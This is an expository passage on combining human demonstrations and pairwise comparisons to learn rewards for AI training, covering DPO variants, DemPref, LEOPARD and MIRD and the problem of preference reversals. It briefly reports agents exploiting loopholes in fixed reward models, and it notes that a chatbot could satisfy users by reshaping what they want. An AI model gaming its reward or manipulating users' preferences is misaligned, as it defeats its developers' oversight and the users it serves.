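The first part fits the agent's estimates of each action's value to the learned reward. The imitation part requires the estimated value of the tester's action to exceed that of any other action by a set margin. The last part keeps the network's weights small. A larger λ₂ makes it harder for the comparisons to pull the agent away from the tester's play.

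Combining demonstrations with only about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents without demonstrations made no progress because they never explored far enough to produce clips worth comparing. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

Each signal also hurt performance in at least one game. In *Private Eye*, comparisons made the agent perform much worse than it did with imitation alone, unless Ibarz and colleagues also used the demonstrations to generate extra comparisons. In the racing game *Enduro*, demonstrations held the agent back because the tester played relatively poorly.

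A preference reversal isn't needed to explain any of this. In most runs, a program made the comparisons from the game score. In some runs, human contractors made them instead, and their aims differed from maximizing the score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they marked the agent down for dying, which doesn't lower the score. But the researchers measured success by the score, so any human preference that departed from it counted as an error.

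### Demonstrations as a starting belief

Robotics researchers have used a different kind of sequence. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a robot arm's distance from an obstacle. Their method, DemPref, starts with all weights equally likely. After the demonstrations, the belief in any set of weights w is proportional to

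exp(β_D × total reward of the demonstrations under w)

where β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. The robot then shows the person two movements and asks which is better. For each answer, it multiplies its belief by the Bradley-Terry probability of that choice.

Unlike reward-rational choice, this formula leaves out the sum over everything else the person could have done. It therefore favours weights that give the demonstrations a high reward, even if other movements would earn a higher one.

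Comparisons outweigh demonstrations here if there are enough of them or if the developer assumes they are more reliable. It doesn't matter that they come later, because multiplication gives the same belief in any order. Suppose Ruth's writing puts the odds at 10 to 1 that she prefers short answers, and she is 2.7 times as likely to pick a long answer if she prefers long ones. After she picks three long answers, the odds are about 2 to 1 that she prefers them.

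The developer can also favor one signal in advance. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) usually set the coefficient to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, which gives a demonstration's reward one-fiftieth of the weight. Both teams cite Basu and colleagues' finding that people prefer a car that drives more cautiously than they do. They knew the signals could conflict and resolved this by assuming that comparisons are closer to what people want.

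Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the robot can ask better questions after seeing one. The proof assumes that the robot will get both signals and that its model of the person is right. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations cast doubt on the usual order, but in them the program could choose which signal to request.

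The new rule favors questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. An older rule considered only the robot's uncertainty, so it would rate a pair of identical movements as an ideal question. People found the new rule's questions easier. Easier questions should make the answers less noisy, because people waver most when the two options are similar, but they wouldn't correct a consistent difference between what people demonstrate and what they pick.

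In Palan and colleagues' simulations, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught the program as much as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a landing task and 20 with a robot arm. Three demonstrations worked less well than one with the arm, because good demonstrations are hard to produce with it and several poor ones made the program more confident in the wrong weights. Demonstrations that systematically misrepresent someone's preferences would have the same effect.

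They also had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a block. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. People judged the robot trained with comparisons better at the task (p = 0.02). Some robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to weight avoiding the block so heavily that they didn't reach for the goal when the block was closer.

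The study shows that adding comparisons helped, but not that the demonstration did, because no robot learned from comparisons alone. The same people gave both signals for the same task, so the researchers could also have tested procedure invariance by fitting weights to each person's demonstrations and comparisons separately and checking whether the weights matched. A mismatch would still have been hard to interpret, since many participants struggled with the keyboard controls.

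### Training on both at once

Li and colleagues propose fitting one reward to both signals at the same time. They maximise

w × (fit to demonstrations) + (fit to comparisons)

The first term is the average log probability of the demonstrations under the model that would be best for the current reward. The second is the average log probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. Training alternates between optimising the language model for the current reward and updating the reward. Each update raises the reward of demonstrations relative to the model's own answers, and the reward of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. If w is 0, the demonstrations no longer affect the reward, and the method becomes the ordinary reward modelling and reinforcement learning of RLHF.

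A cheaper version has no separate reward model. It adds an *imitation term* to direct preference optimization and maximises the average of

w × log π(demonstration) + log σ(β × [log(π(winner) / π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π₀(loser))])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The parameter β controls how far the trained model can move from the starting model.

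The imitation term can help even when demonstrations and comparisons agree. The comparison term depends only on the winning answer's probability relative to the losing answer's. If the winner's probability falls from 10% to 5% while the loser's falls from 10% to 1%, the comparison term improves, although the model now gives the better answer half as often. An imitation term applied to the winning answer discourages this. Developers who use the winning answers as their demonstrations get this protection without adding a second signal about what people want.

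With separately written demonstrations, the term can pull against the comparisons, and w determines which signal prevails. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives A with probability

(0.38w + 0.62) / (w + 1)

Every response counts equally when w is the number of demonstrations divided by the number of comparisons. This gives the same percentages as pooling the data did in the last section. The table compares these percentages with those from training in sequence at a penalty strength of 1.

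| Ruth's responses | Model gives A: trained in sequence | Model gives A: trained on both at once |
|---|---|---|
| 300 demonstrations (38% A), 100 comparisons (62% A) | 50% | 44% |
| 100 demonstrations (38% A), 300 comparisons (62% A) | 50% | 56% |
| Both 62% A, in any amounts | 73% | 62% |

Li and colleagues fault training in sequence for ignoring how much data lies behind each signal and for exaggerating a preference that both signals share. In one of their examples, two answers are equally good, 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, and 10 comparisons favor the first 6 to 4. Training in sequence gives the first answer 60% of the time, while joint training gives it 51%.

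The argument for merging the two signals is sound if both are noisy measurements of one preference. In that case, adding 300 comparisons to 100 demonstrations halves the typical error, from about 5 percentage points to 2.5. If the signals measure different things, the extra data only make the compromise between them more precise, as in the last section.

In the experiments, joint training did better than training in sequence. The first experiments used Pythia, a family of small open models, with 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. A separate reward model gave the jointly trained one-billion-parameter model an average score of 1.17, against 0.71 for standard RLHF. With 10,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed, with scores of 1.19 and 0.90. The "demonstrations" were winning answers from the same dataset as the comparisons, so the two signals had little chance of conflicting.

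The larger experiment trained Mistral 7B on 208,000 demonstrations written by ChatGPT and, from a separate dataset, 61,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. Any conflict between the demonstrations and comparisons would therefore reflect only the tendencies of those two AI models. The scores are averages over six tests, including tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions.

| Training method | Average score |
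|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 63.2% |
| The same with an imitation term | 64.3% |
| Full joint training | 64.8% |

Li and colleagues also varied the weight on the imitation term. They call the improvement robust because every version beat direct preference optimization alone. But the average score rose each time they gave the demonstrations less influence, from 63.5% at a weight of 0.01 to 63.8% at 0.001 and 64.3% at 0.0001. The score on school mathematics problems rose from 36.6% to 39.8%. These tests have correct answers, so they don't measure which weight produces the answers people want. If Ruth prefers brevity when writing and detail when comparing, a mathematics score can't help a developer choose between them.

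### Treating demonstrations as winners

Li and colleagues tested another version that ranks each demonstration above an answer from the model being trained. It averaged 64.5% on the same tests. DITTO uses this idea to learn one person's writing style. Ibarz and colleagues used an early form of it, generating extra comparisons that always ranked the tester's play above the agent's.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) generalizes this idea with a method called LEOPARD. It represents feedback as *partial orders*, rankings that can leave some pairs unranked. Positive demonstrations rank above everything the agent does, while negative demonstrations, which show what to avoid, usually rank below it. People can also rank demonstrations against each other. Each pairwise comparison is treated as a ranking of two items.

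For an item i in one of these rankings, the likelihood is

P(i beats everything ranked below it) = exp(β r(i)) / (exp(β r(i)) + sum of exp(β r(k)) over every k ranked below i)

LEOPARD multiplies these probabilities over all items and rankings. It then fits a reward function that makes the product large, with a penalty for rewards that jump sharply from one moment to the next. It trains the agent on that reward function, adds the agent's new behaviour to the rankings, and repeats the cycle.

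When only one item ranks below i, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If β is 1, Ruth's demonstration has reward 2, and the model has written three answers with rewards 1, 1 and 0, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 2.72 + 1), or 53%. The sum covers only answers the model has produced, so it is short enough to calculate, unlike the one in reward-rational choice.

Suppose the model writes a page with a sample letter. LEOPARD ranks Ruth's four sentences above the page without her comparing them. If she then compares the two answers and picks the page, the data contain two opposite rankings. The best fit gives the answers equal rewards, and each ranking adds log 2, about 0.69, to the loss. Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss is below log 2, the learned reward agrees with every piece of feedback, so a contradiction always keeps the loss above that level. Careless clicks do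 too, so in a large dataset the developer couldn't conclude from a high loss that people had expressed different preferences when writing and when comparing.

Demonstrations also require larger reward gaps than comparisons do. To have a 90% probability of being chosen, the winner of a comparison needs a reward 2.2 higher than its one rival's, while a demonstration set against 100 model answers with equal rewards needs one 6.8 higher than theirs. Brown and colleagues partly offset this by weighting each kind of feedback by its quantity, which again gives the larger dataset more influence.

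A harder problem is the assumption that a demonstration will always be better than the agent's behavior, even after more training. This assumption fails once the agent outperforms the person. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiment with *Breakout*, where players knock down a wall with a ball, the tester never used the effective tactic of tunnelling behind the wall. Ranking the tester's play above the agent's lowered the agent's score. Language models now often write better than the people who might supply demonstrations, so the same mistake is likely when training them.

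Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated control tasks, with 16 runs per task. The agent that learned from both demonstrations and comparisons got half as much of each as the agents that learned from only one. The last column shows the best result from an older method that trains on demonstrations and then on comparisons. Higher scores are better.

| Task | LEOPARD, comparisons | LEOPARD, demonstrations | LEOPARD, both | Older method, in sequence |
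|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (a running robot) | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 | 580 | 670 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 | −34 | −140 | −1,720 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 | −766 |

LEOPARD easily beat training on the two signals in sequence. There is weaker evidence that using both signals is better than using one. The combination beat comparisons alone in every task, but it beat demonstrations alone in only two, and those margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

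When trained only on demonstrations, the older method scored 1,780 on the Ant task and 849 on Cliff Walking, far better than when it was trained on demonstrations and then on comparisons. The version trained in sequence had half as many demonstrations, which may explain part of the drop. Brown and colleagues also warn that later training can make a reward model forget what only the demonstrations contained. If that happened here, the comparisons overrode the demonstrations even though the two agreed.

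### Whether the signals could have disagreed

The demonstrations and comparisons used to test LEOPARD agreed because Brown and colleagues generated both from the same known reward. They trained agents to maximise this reward and used the agents' behaviour as demonstrations. For each comparison, a program picked a winner with a probability that depended on the difference in reward between the two options. The Cliff Walking comparisons differed slightly because they also gave credit for getting closer to the goal. LEOPARD's results therefore show how well it combines signals that agree, but not whether human demonstrations and comparisons agree.

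Most of the other experiments have the same limitation or one close to it.

| Experiment | Who or what supplied the demonstrations | Who or what supplied the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games, most runs | A human game tester | A program using the game score |
| Atari games, some runs | The same tester | Human contractors |
| DemPref, simulations | A program maximising a known reward | A program using the same reward |
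| DemPref, real robot arm | 15 people | The same 15 people |
| Joint training, Pythia | Winning answers from a comparison dataset | Other pairs from that dataset |
| Joint training, Mistral 7B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| Joint training, simulated robots and film reviews | An agent trained on a known reward | Weaker versions of that agent, ranked by the same reward |

Only the robot-arm study collected both signals from the same people. Everyone received instructions on what the robot should do, which left little room for personal preferences beyond how to balance those instructions.

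According to Brown and colleagues, training language models on the two signals in sequence was still standard in 2025. They think LEOPARD would be easy to apply to language models but haven't tried it. Sun and van der Schaar's review from the same year lists learning from demonstrations and learning from preferences as separate problems.

### Why merging can help anyway

The best argument for merging is that demonstrations and comparisons provide information about different behaviour. In Li and colleagues' simulated Hopper task, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, the demonstrations scored about 3,560 on average, while the winners of the comparisons scored about 3,020 and the losers 2,350. A reward model trained only on those comparisons has to extrapolate to judge excellent hopping, because its training data contains hardly any.

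A demonstration also conveys more information than a comparison. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a choice between two options provides at most one bit, the equivalent of a yes or no. One recording of a movement covers its speed, path and distance from every obstacle. In the Atari games that benefited, a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly.

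Comparisons cover mistakes that a competent person would never demonstrate. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on fixed reward models taken from successful runs. In three games, the agents found loopholes, so the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. Annotators who kept comparing the agent's latest play could mark such behaviour down as soon as it appeared.

Merging can therefore be worthwhile even if one signal ranks some answers wrongly. Ruth's demonstrations could teach a model to mention the itemised list and the small claims court, while her comparisons teach it how long the answer should be. But her demonstrations would have to be the better guide to content and her comparisons the better guide to length, and the developer would have to know that. The developer also couldn't separate content from length by adjusting the penalty, the imitation weight or the size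 of each dataset, because each makes a whole signal count for more or less.

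## What to do when the signals conflict

A developer who fits separate models to Ruth's demonstrations and comparisons may find that she weighs accuracy against brevity differently when she writes than when she compares. If the developer merges the two signals anyway, the size of a dataset or the strength of a penalty determines which one prevails. To choose a response deliberately, the developer has to decide what the conflict means.

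| What the conflict means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Ruth has stable preferences, but the tasks are new to her or the questions unclear | Improve the tasks until her answers agree |
| Ruth works out her preferences while answering, so they depend on the task | Keep only the rankings that both tasks support |
| One signal is wrong, and nobody knows which | Stay uncertain, and ask her when it matters |
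| Each signal is right for a different situation | Use the one that matches how people will use the model |
| What Ruth prefers is the wrong thing to aim for | Train the model towards something else |

One position needn't cover everything. Ruth might have a stable wish for accurate answers but no view about sample letters until she sees one.

### If experience uncovers stable preferences

Charles Plott, one of the two economists who tried to discredit preference reversals in 1979, later offered a way to reconcile them with economics, the *discovered preference hypothesis*, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott held that everyone has coherent preferences but doesn't always act on them. In his view, biases can sway people in an unfamiliar task, but with enough practice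 and a good enough incentive, they make considered choices that reflect their underlying preferences.

If that is true of Ruth, the developer has a measurement problem. She should practise both tasks, get clearer instructions and find out how her answers turned out. Her job currently gives her no such feedback.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott took rationality for granted and used psychology only to explain departures from it. He compared this to a science of vision that explains illusions but treats accurate sight as needing no explanation. The evidence also counts against the hypothesis. Sugden and three other economists tested it around 2000 and found that people often still violated expected utility theory after practising repeatedly for money, sometimes in markets. In the gambling experiments, markets and watching the bets play out made reversals rarer but didn't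 eliminate them.

Suppose that after a month of feedback Ruth's demonstrations and comparisons agree. She may have discovered what she wanted or learned a habit. The developer could check by having half the labellers practise writing first and the other half practise comparing first, with the same feedback. If practice uncovers preferences people already had, both halves should end up with the same ranking of answers. If each half ends up closer to the ranking from the task it started with, practice has helped to form the preferences.

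### Teaching people to answer as the formula assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed how people express their preferences rather than the formula used to interpret them. Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. They then saw pairs of short drives and picked the one they preferred from each pair.

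Someone could prefer a drive because it earned more points or because it showed better decisions. Suppose two drives start 10 moves from the destination and last three moves each. The first collects two coins but ends 13 moves away, and the second collects nothing but ends 7 moves away. The first is ahead on points, −1 to −3. But if both vehicles then go straight to the destination, the first finishes with 36 points and the second with 40. A program will learn the wrong rewards if it assumes people are counting points when they are judging decisions.

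The researchers tried to move people towards one way of judging or the other. They showed people each drive's points or a measure of how good its decisions were, or trained them to work these out. In the mildest version, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| What changed | Intended basis for judging | People (changed / unchanged) | Closer to the intended basis? |
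|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Points | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Numbers displayed | Decisions | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Decisions | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | Decisions | 10 / 10 | No |
| New question | Points | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) |
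| New question | Decisions | 9 / 9 | Not significantly |

The significance tests treat each judgment as a separate observation, so ten people who each judged 50 pairs count as 500 observations. Some of the differences between groups may therefore be due to who was in them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that training in how to judge decisions didn't carry over to the new game because it was tiring, and they note that untrained people already judged largely by decisions.

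Rewording a question can also fail or have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither new wording significantly moved people towards the basis it was meant to encourage, and one significantly moved them towards a different one.

The program usually learned better rewards from people whose judgments the researchers had influenced. In one exception, people trained to count points in the original game were much more consistent about it than untrained people, but the program learned worse rewards from them. Getting people to judge by a formula isn't enough if the formula is a poor way to recover what they value.

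A more basic worry is that a developer could use these methods to manufacture agreement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how a person turns rewards into choices, not the rewards themselves. That distinction is clear in the game, because the researchers assigned the rewards and could check what the program learned against them. Nobody assigned Ruth's rewards, so hers can't be checked that way. If a developer trained her to give accuracy 70% of the weight in both tasks, her demonstrations and comparisons would agree only because of the training.

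Some rewording is easier to defend. The researchers cite earlier findings that people change their judgments when they think a system will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. Telling Ruth to answer as she would for a real tenant could remove that distortion without telling her how much accuracy matters.

They also suggest deliberately asking people to judge results and decisions as two separate questions. A program learns from judgments of results that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from judgments of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake. These answers conflict only if the program treats them as answers to the same question.

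### Keeping only the rankings that no procedure contradicts

Plott's hypothesis assumes that people have preferences to discover. Slovic's *The construction of preference* (1995) describes the view that people often construct their preferences as they answer. This view had emerged from two decades of research, including his own experiments with Lichtenstein. Their 2006 book of the same title raises the question of in what sense preferences exist at all if different methods rank the options differently.

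Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, apply this idea to AI and conclude that asking people for their preferences influences the preferences they form. If so, no method of asking is neutral. A blank page leads Ruth towards one ranking, a pair of answers leads her towards another, and a third method would add its own influence.

Her answers can still be useful, because the methods agree about many options. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel propose relying on that agreement. Under their rule, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the method of asking. If the methods disagree, x and y stay unranked. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim gives the example of someone whose price for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on how the question is asked. An economist following the rule would conclude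 only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person.

Adding two more answers to Ruth's A and B from the earlier example shows the rule's downside. Ruth still gives accuracy 70% of the weight when she compares answers and 50% when she writes one.

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Reward when comparing | Reward when writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Answer B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
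| Answer C | 7 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Answer D | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 |

Both tasks rank C last, so the developer can rule it out, even though C is more accurate than B. But the tasks disagree about every pair among A, B and D, so three of the six pairs stay unranked and the developer can't pick a winner from these results.

The larger the conflict, the more pairs the rule can leave unranked. Here, a pair stays unranked if the more accurate answer loses between 1 and 2.33 points of brevity for each point of accuracy it gains. If Ruth gave accuracy 55% of the weight when comparing, that range would shrink to between 1 and 1.22, and all six pairs would be ranked, with B first. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their rule approaches the standard economic one as inconsistencies get smaller. They accept that it can leave much unranked when conflicts are severe.

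One advantage is that the rule can't go in circles. Suppose it put A above B, B above C and C above A. That would mean Ruth never picks an answer when the one above it is available. But if she had to choose from all three, the one above her pick would always be available, so any choice would contradict the ranking. This proof requires knowing what she would choose from all three, which pairwise comparisons don't reveal, so a developer who collects only pairs could still end up with a circle.

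Real choices are also noisier than the rule allows. If Ruth picks A over B 62% of the time, a strict reading leaves the two unranked because she sometimes picks B, even if she does so only out of carelessness. The developer could instead treat an answer as inferior if she picks it less than half the time under every method. But then circles can return, because she might pick each of three answers only a third of the time when all three are on offer.

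The rule is hard to apply when training a model, because a reward model gives every answer a number and so cannot mark two answers as unranked. If the developer drops the disputed pairs from the training data, the reward model will still rank A, B and D by extrapolating from the other pairs, and its scores will not show the uncertainty.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to narrow the range by excluding choices a person made while misunderstanding the options. Americans in Britain sometimes step into traffic after looking only to the left, which isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit. In the same way, if it never occurred to Ruth that an answer could contain a sample letter, her demonstrations shouldn't count as evidence against one. A developer could ask her afterwards whether she had considered it, which is much easier to settle than which of her answers shows her true preference.

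### Staying uncertain about which signal is wrong

In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) assume instead that a true reward exists but at least one signal misrepresents it. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A program that learns from her words will be confident that she wants toast, and one that learns from her behaviour will be confident that she wants cake. The researchers want a program with both kinds of evidence to be less confident about which she wants.

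Multiplying the likelihoods can make a program confident in an answer that each signal alone makes look unlikely. Suppose a program is helping Alice book a flight, and she might want the fastest, the cheapest or something in between. The probability that she would say what she said is 99% if she wants the fastest, 1% if she wants something in between and 1 in 100,000 if she wants the cheapest. Her past bookings give the same figures with fastest and cheapest swapped. Multiplying gives 1 in 10,000 for something in between and about 1 in 100,000 for each of the others. If all three were equally likely to begin with, the program is 83% sure that she wants something in between.

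When signals conflict like this, every possible reward fits at least one of them very badly. The result then depends on the tiny probabilities in the model of human behaviour, which are the part a developer is least likely to get right.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an example with specific flights and weights. Alice's words imply that an hour matters nine times as much as a dollar, but her past bookings imply the reverse. Lower scores in the table are better.

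| Flight | Her words (dollars + 9 × hours) | Her bookings (9 × dollars + hours) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 50 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 35 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 40 |
| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 50 |

The program would pick the most expensive flight based on what she says, but the cheapest based on her bookings. If it averages the weights, it picks the $2 flight, which it would not pick from either signal alone. That flight might suit her, but the program has no evidence for that beyond the decision to average.

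One signal implies that an hour is worth $9 to her, and the other implies about 11 cents. Each flight is the best choice for some value in that range. The 9-hour flight is best if an hour is worth less than 25 cents to her, the $2 flight if it is worth between 25 cents and $1.33, the $6 flight between $1.33 and $3, and the $9 flight above $3. So the researchers conclude that the assistant should ask before it books. A good first question is whether she would take the $2 flight or the $6 one, because her answer rules out half of the flights, and a second question would identify the best one.

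To act sensibly before it has asked, a program needs a range of plausible rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues set four requirements for that range:

- It should include rewards that combine parts of both signals, such as the weight on dollars from one and the weight on hours from the other, since each signal may be wrong about something different.
- It should include all the trade-offs between those that the two signals imply.
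- If both signals lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the range should lead to it too.
- The behaviours that the two signals favour should come up about equally often.

No method can fully meet all of these requirements. A range wide enough to allow for errors in both signals will sometimes cast doubt on points where the signals agree.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds the range from simulated behaviour:

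1. Choose a random percentage, say 30%.
2. Simulate a set of actions, 30% of them by an agent pursuing one signal's reward and the rest by an agent pursuing the other's.
3. Find the single reward that best explains the whole set, assuming that whoever acted was competent but somewhat noisy.
4. Repeat with new percentages to get many rewards.

Every reward found this way leads to a mixture of the two original behaviours. The researchers prove that acting on any of these rewards is, on average, at least as good as acting on the worse signal. This guarantee is reassuring if one signal is roughly right, but not if both are badly wrong.

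MIRD handles the flight example poorly. In any mixture of the cheapest and most expensive flights, dollars plus hours average 10, whereas the total is 7 for the $2 flight and 8 for the $6 flight. A reward that often led to either middle flight would bring the average below 10, so MIRD leaves such rewards out. The assistant would stay undecided between the two extremes and nearly rule out the flights in between. A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates agents whose rewards take some weights from each signal. Giving dollars and hours a weight of 1 each favours the $2 flight, so the assistant can consider the middle flights again.

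The toy experiments used a simulated kitchen with a limited supply of flour. The agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it couldn't undo any step. The researchers combined each method with a planner that avoids ruling out goals it might later need to pursue.

In one test, one signal strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. Adding the rewards led the agent to make cake or toast straight away. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which could still become cake or toast but not pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour unused, so that it could still make pasta if both signals were wrong and pasta was best. The right behaviour depends on how wrong the signals could be, which can't be determined from the signals themselves.

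Another test made the reward for toast much larger than the reward for cake. Adding the two rewards always produced toast, because the larger reward outweighed the smaller one. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to produce toast for this reason, though they sometimes did nothing when they should have made dough. The researchers ran each test five times and did not test the methods with an agent that could ask questions.

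In Ruth's case, the model could give the tenant four sentences and end by offering to draft a letter. This satisfies the preference for brevity Ruth showed on Monday, and the tenant can still get the letter she preferred on Thursday by replying. It works because the features on which her preferences seem to conflict can be added later. The same approach wouldn't work for tone, because the first answer must already have one.

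### Asking people which answer they stand by

Bernheim and Rangel doubt that asking someone which of their conflicting answers to trust settles anything, because choosing between two choices is another choice, made under its own conditions. If it conflicts with the others, the developer would need a further question to decide whether to trust it, and so on without end. The same applies to Alice's flights. Asking her to pick between $2 and $6 is itself a comparison, so her answer will have whatever biases comparisons have.

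Kahneman was more hopeful. In emails that Sugden published, he wrote that people often feel that some of their choices are closer to their "true self", such as those they make calmly or with time to reflect. He described informal trials with a puzzle about theatre tickets. People who were first asked to imagine losing a ticket often said they wouldn't buy another. When they then imagined losing the same amount of cash instead, they said they would still buy a ticket. People who were asked about the cash first said they would buy a ticket, and gave the same answer about the lost ticket. Kahneman took this as a sign that people trusted their answer about the cash more.

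Ruth could run a similar test. Some labellers would write an answer and then immediately compare two, while others would compare first and then write. Suppose those who compared first included a letter in their own answers, and those who wrote first still picked the answer with a letter. The comparison would then look like the judgment people stand by. But seeing a letter also gives people the idea of including one, so everyone would need a list of possible features before starting.

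Even Kahneman expected that asking people which of their conflicting answers to keep would sometimes fail. When people discovered they had given conflicting answers to a problem about lives saved and lives lost, they were "dumbfounded" and had no sense of which to keep. The student Lichtenstein interviewed in 1971 was in much the same position. Sugden doubts that people have a true self with settled views about when to trust their own choices. Asking is still worthwhile if some people have a clear answer, as long as the developer lets the others say they don't.

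### Choosing the signal by purpose

Conflicting signals may each be accurate for a different situation, in which case the developer needs to know which situation the model will face. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish conditions of experience from conditions of choice. A car's colour is part of your experience even if someone else picks the car for you. But the order in which a salesman shows you the cars affects only how you choose, so it doesn't matter when someone else chooses.

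With most chatbots, the second answer on Ruth's screen is there only for the comparison. The tenant will see one answer, so ratings of single answers match the tenant's experience better than comparisons do. If a product shows users two drafts and lets them pick, comparisons match the user's experience better. The owner of a self-driving car will be a passenger, so how the students preferred to ride is even more clearly a better guide than how they drove. But when people want emails that sound like them, their own emails are the natural guide.

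It is unclear how much this matters for language models. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, training on comparisons had a clear advantage only when people also judged the results by comparing them. This is a reason to test a model in the format its users will see, whatever its training data.

Even a comparison that matches what the tenant sees on the screen may not show whether the answer serves the tenant's purpose. Like someone who buys the music dictionary with the undamaged cover, a tenant might be pleased with a four-sentence answer and discover a week later that writing the letter is the hard part. Tenants who had tried to get their money back would provide better evidence, which neither demonstrations nor comparisons from Ruth can replace.

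### Whether preferences are the right target

All of these responses still assume that the model should satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist" and argue that researchers should stop treating preferences as basic. They point out that preferences can be antisocial, can change, and are hard to infer from behaviour. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that developers have substituted preferences for values, assuming that preferences adequately represent values.

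Other critics think even perfectly consistent preferences would be a bad target. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, so better measurement wouldn't help. A longer version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the AI-specific problem that a system can satisfy people by changing what they want. If chatbots get Ruth used to long answers, she may come to prefer them, and her future comparisons will then seem to show that the chatbots were right to give them.

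Preference reversals strengthen this case. If Ruth's ranking of two answers depends on how someone asked her, it seems odd to treat either ranking as the standard for a good answer. A developer could instead write down requirements for a good answer about deposits, such as getting the law right and telling the tenant what to do next, and train the model to meet them.

Bernheim accepts that "true preferences" are a fiction, and thinks people weigh up the different parts of their experience only when they need to choose or answer a question. But he still defends relying on well-informed choices. Suppose a woman picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, when it really contains pears. She is wrong about what is in the box, but her liking for bananas is no mistake. An expert who thinks she should like pears more is only expressing a different opinion. Bernheim argues that behavioural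 economics has found many such errors about which options lead to which results, but none about what people ultimately care about.

Written criteria have the same problem. Somebody has to decide whether brevity belongs on the list and how much it counts, and that person's answer may also depend on how they are asked. But other people can read a list and object to it, which they can't easily do with weights implicit in thousands of rankings.

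Bernheim's defence relies on people being the best judges of their own lives, so it doesn't fully apply to AI training. The deposit is the tenant's, and Ruth is a contractor guessing what would help a stranger, so her choices don't deserve the deference that the tenant's would. The argument supports learning from the people who use the answers, and it leaves room for experts to correct Ruth about the law. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* would let evidence override even people's choices about their own lives, for example when those choices lead to serious illness and bring too little in return.

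The objection and the reply both allow a developer to overrule a choice that rests on a misunderstanding. They disagree about cases where a well-informed user wants something that the developer thinks is bad for them, and a conflict between demonstrations and comparisons can't settle that dispute.

### What has been tried on language models

Most of these proposals haven't been applied to chatbots. Bernheim and Rangel designed their rule to judge economic policy, and Bernheim describes an application to retirement savings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested MIRD only in the simulated kitchen. They warn that it could require too much computation to be practical in realistic settings, because every reward in the range requires a separate round of inference.

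Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worked only with grid games. Most language model training uses judgments of single answers, for which counting points and judging decisions give nearly the same result. The researchers expect their methods to be more useful for models that work through many steps, as people increasingly use them to do.

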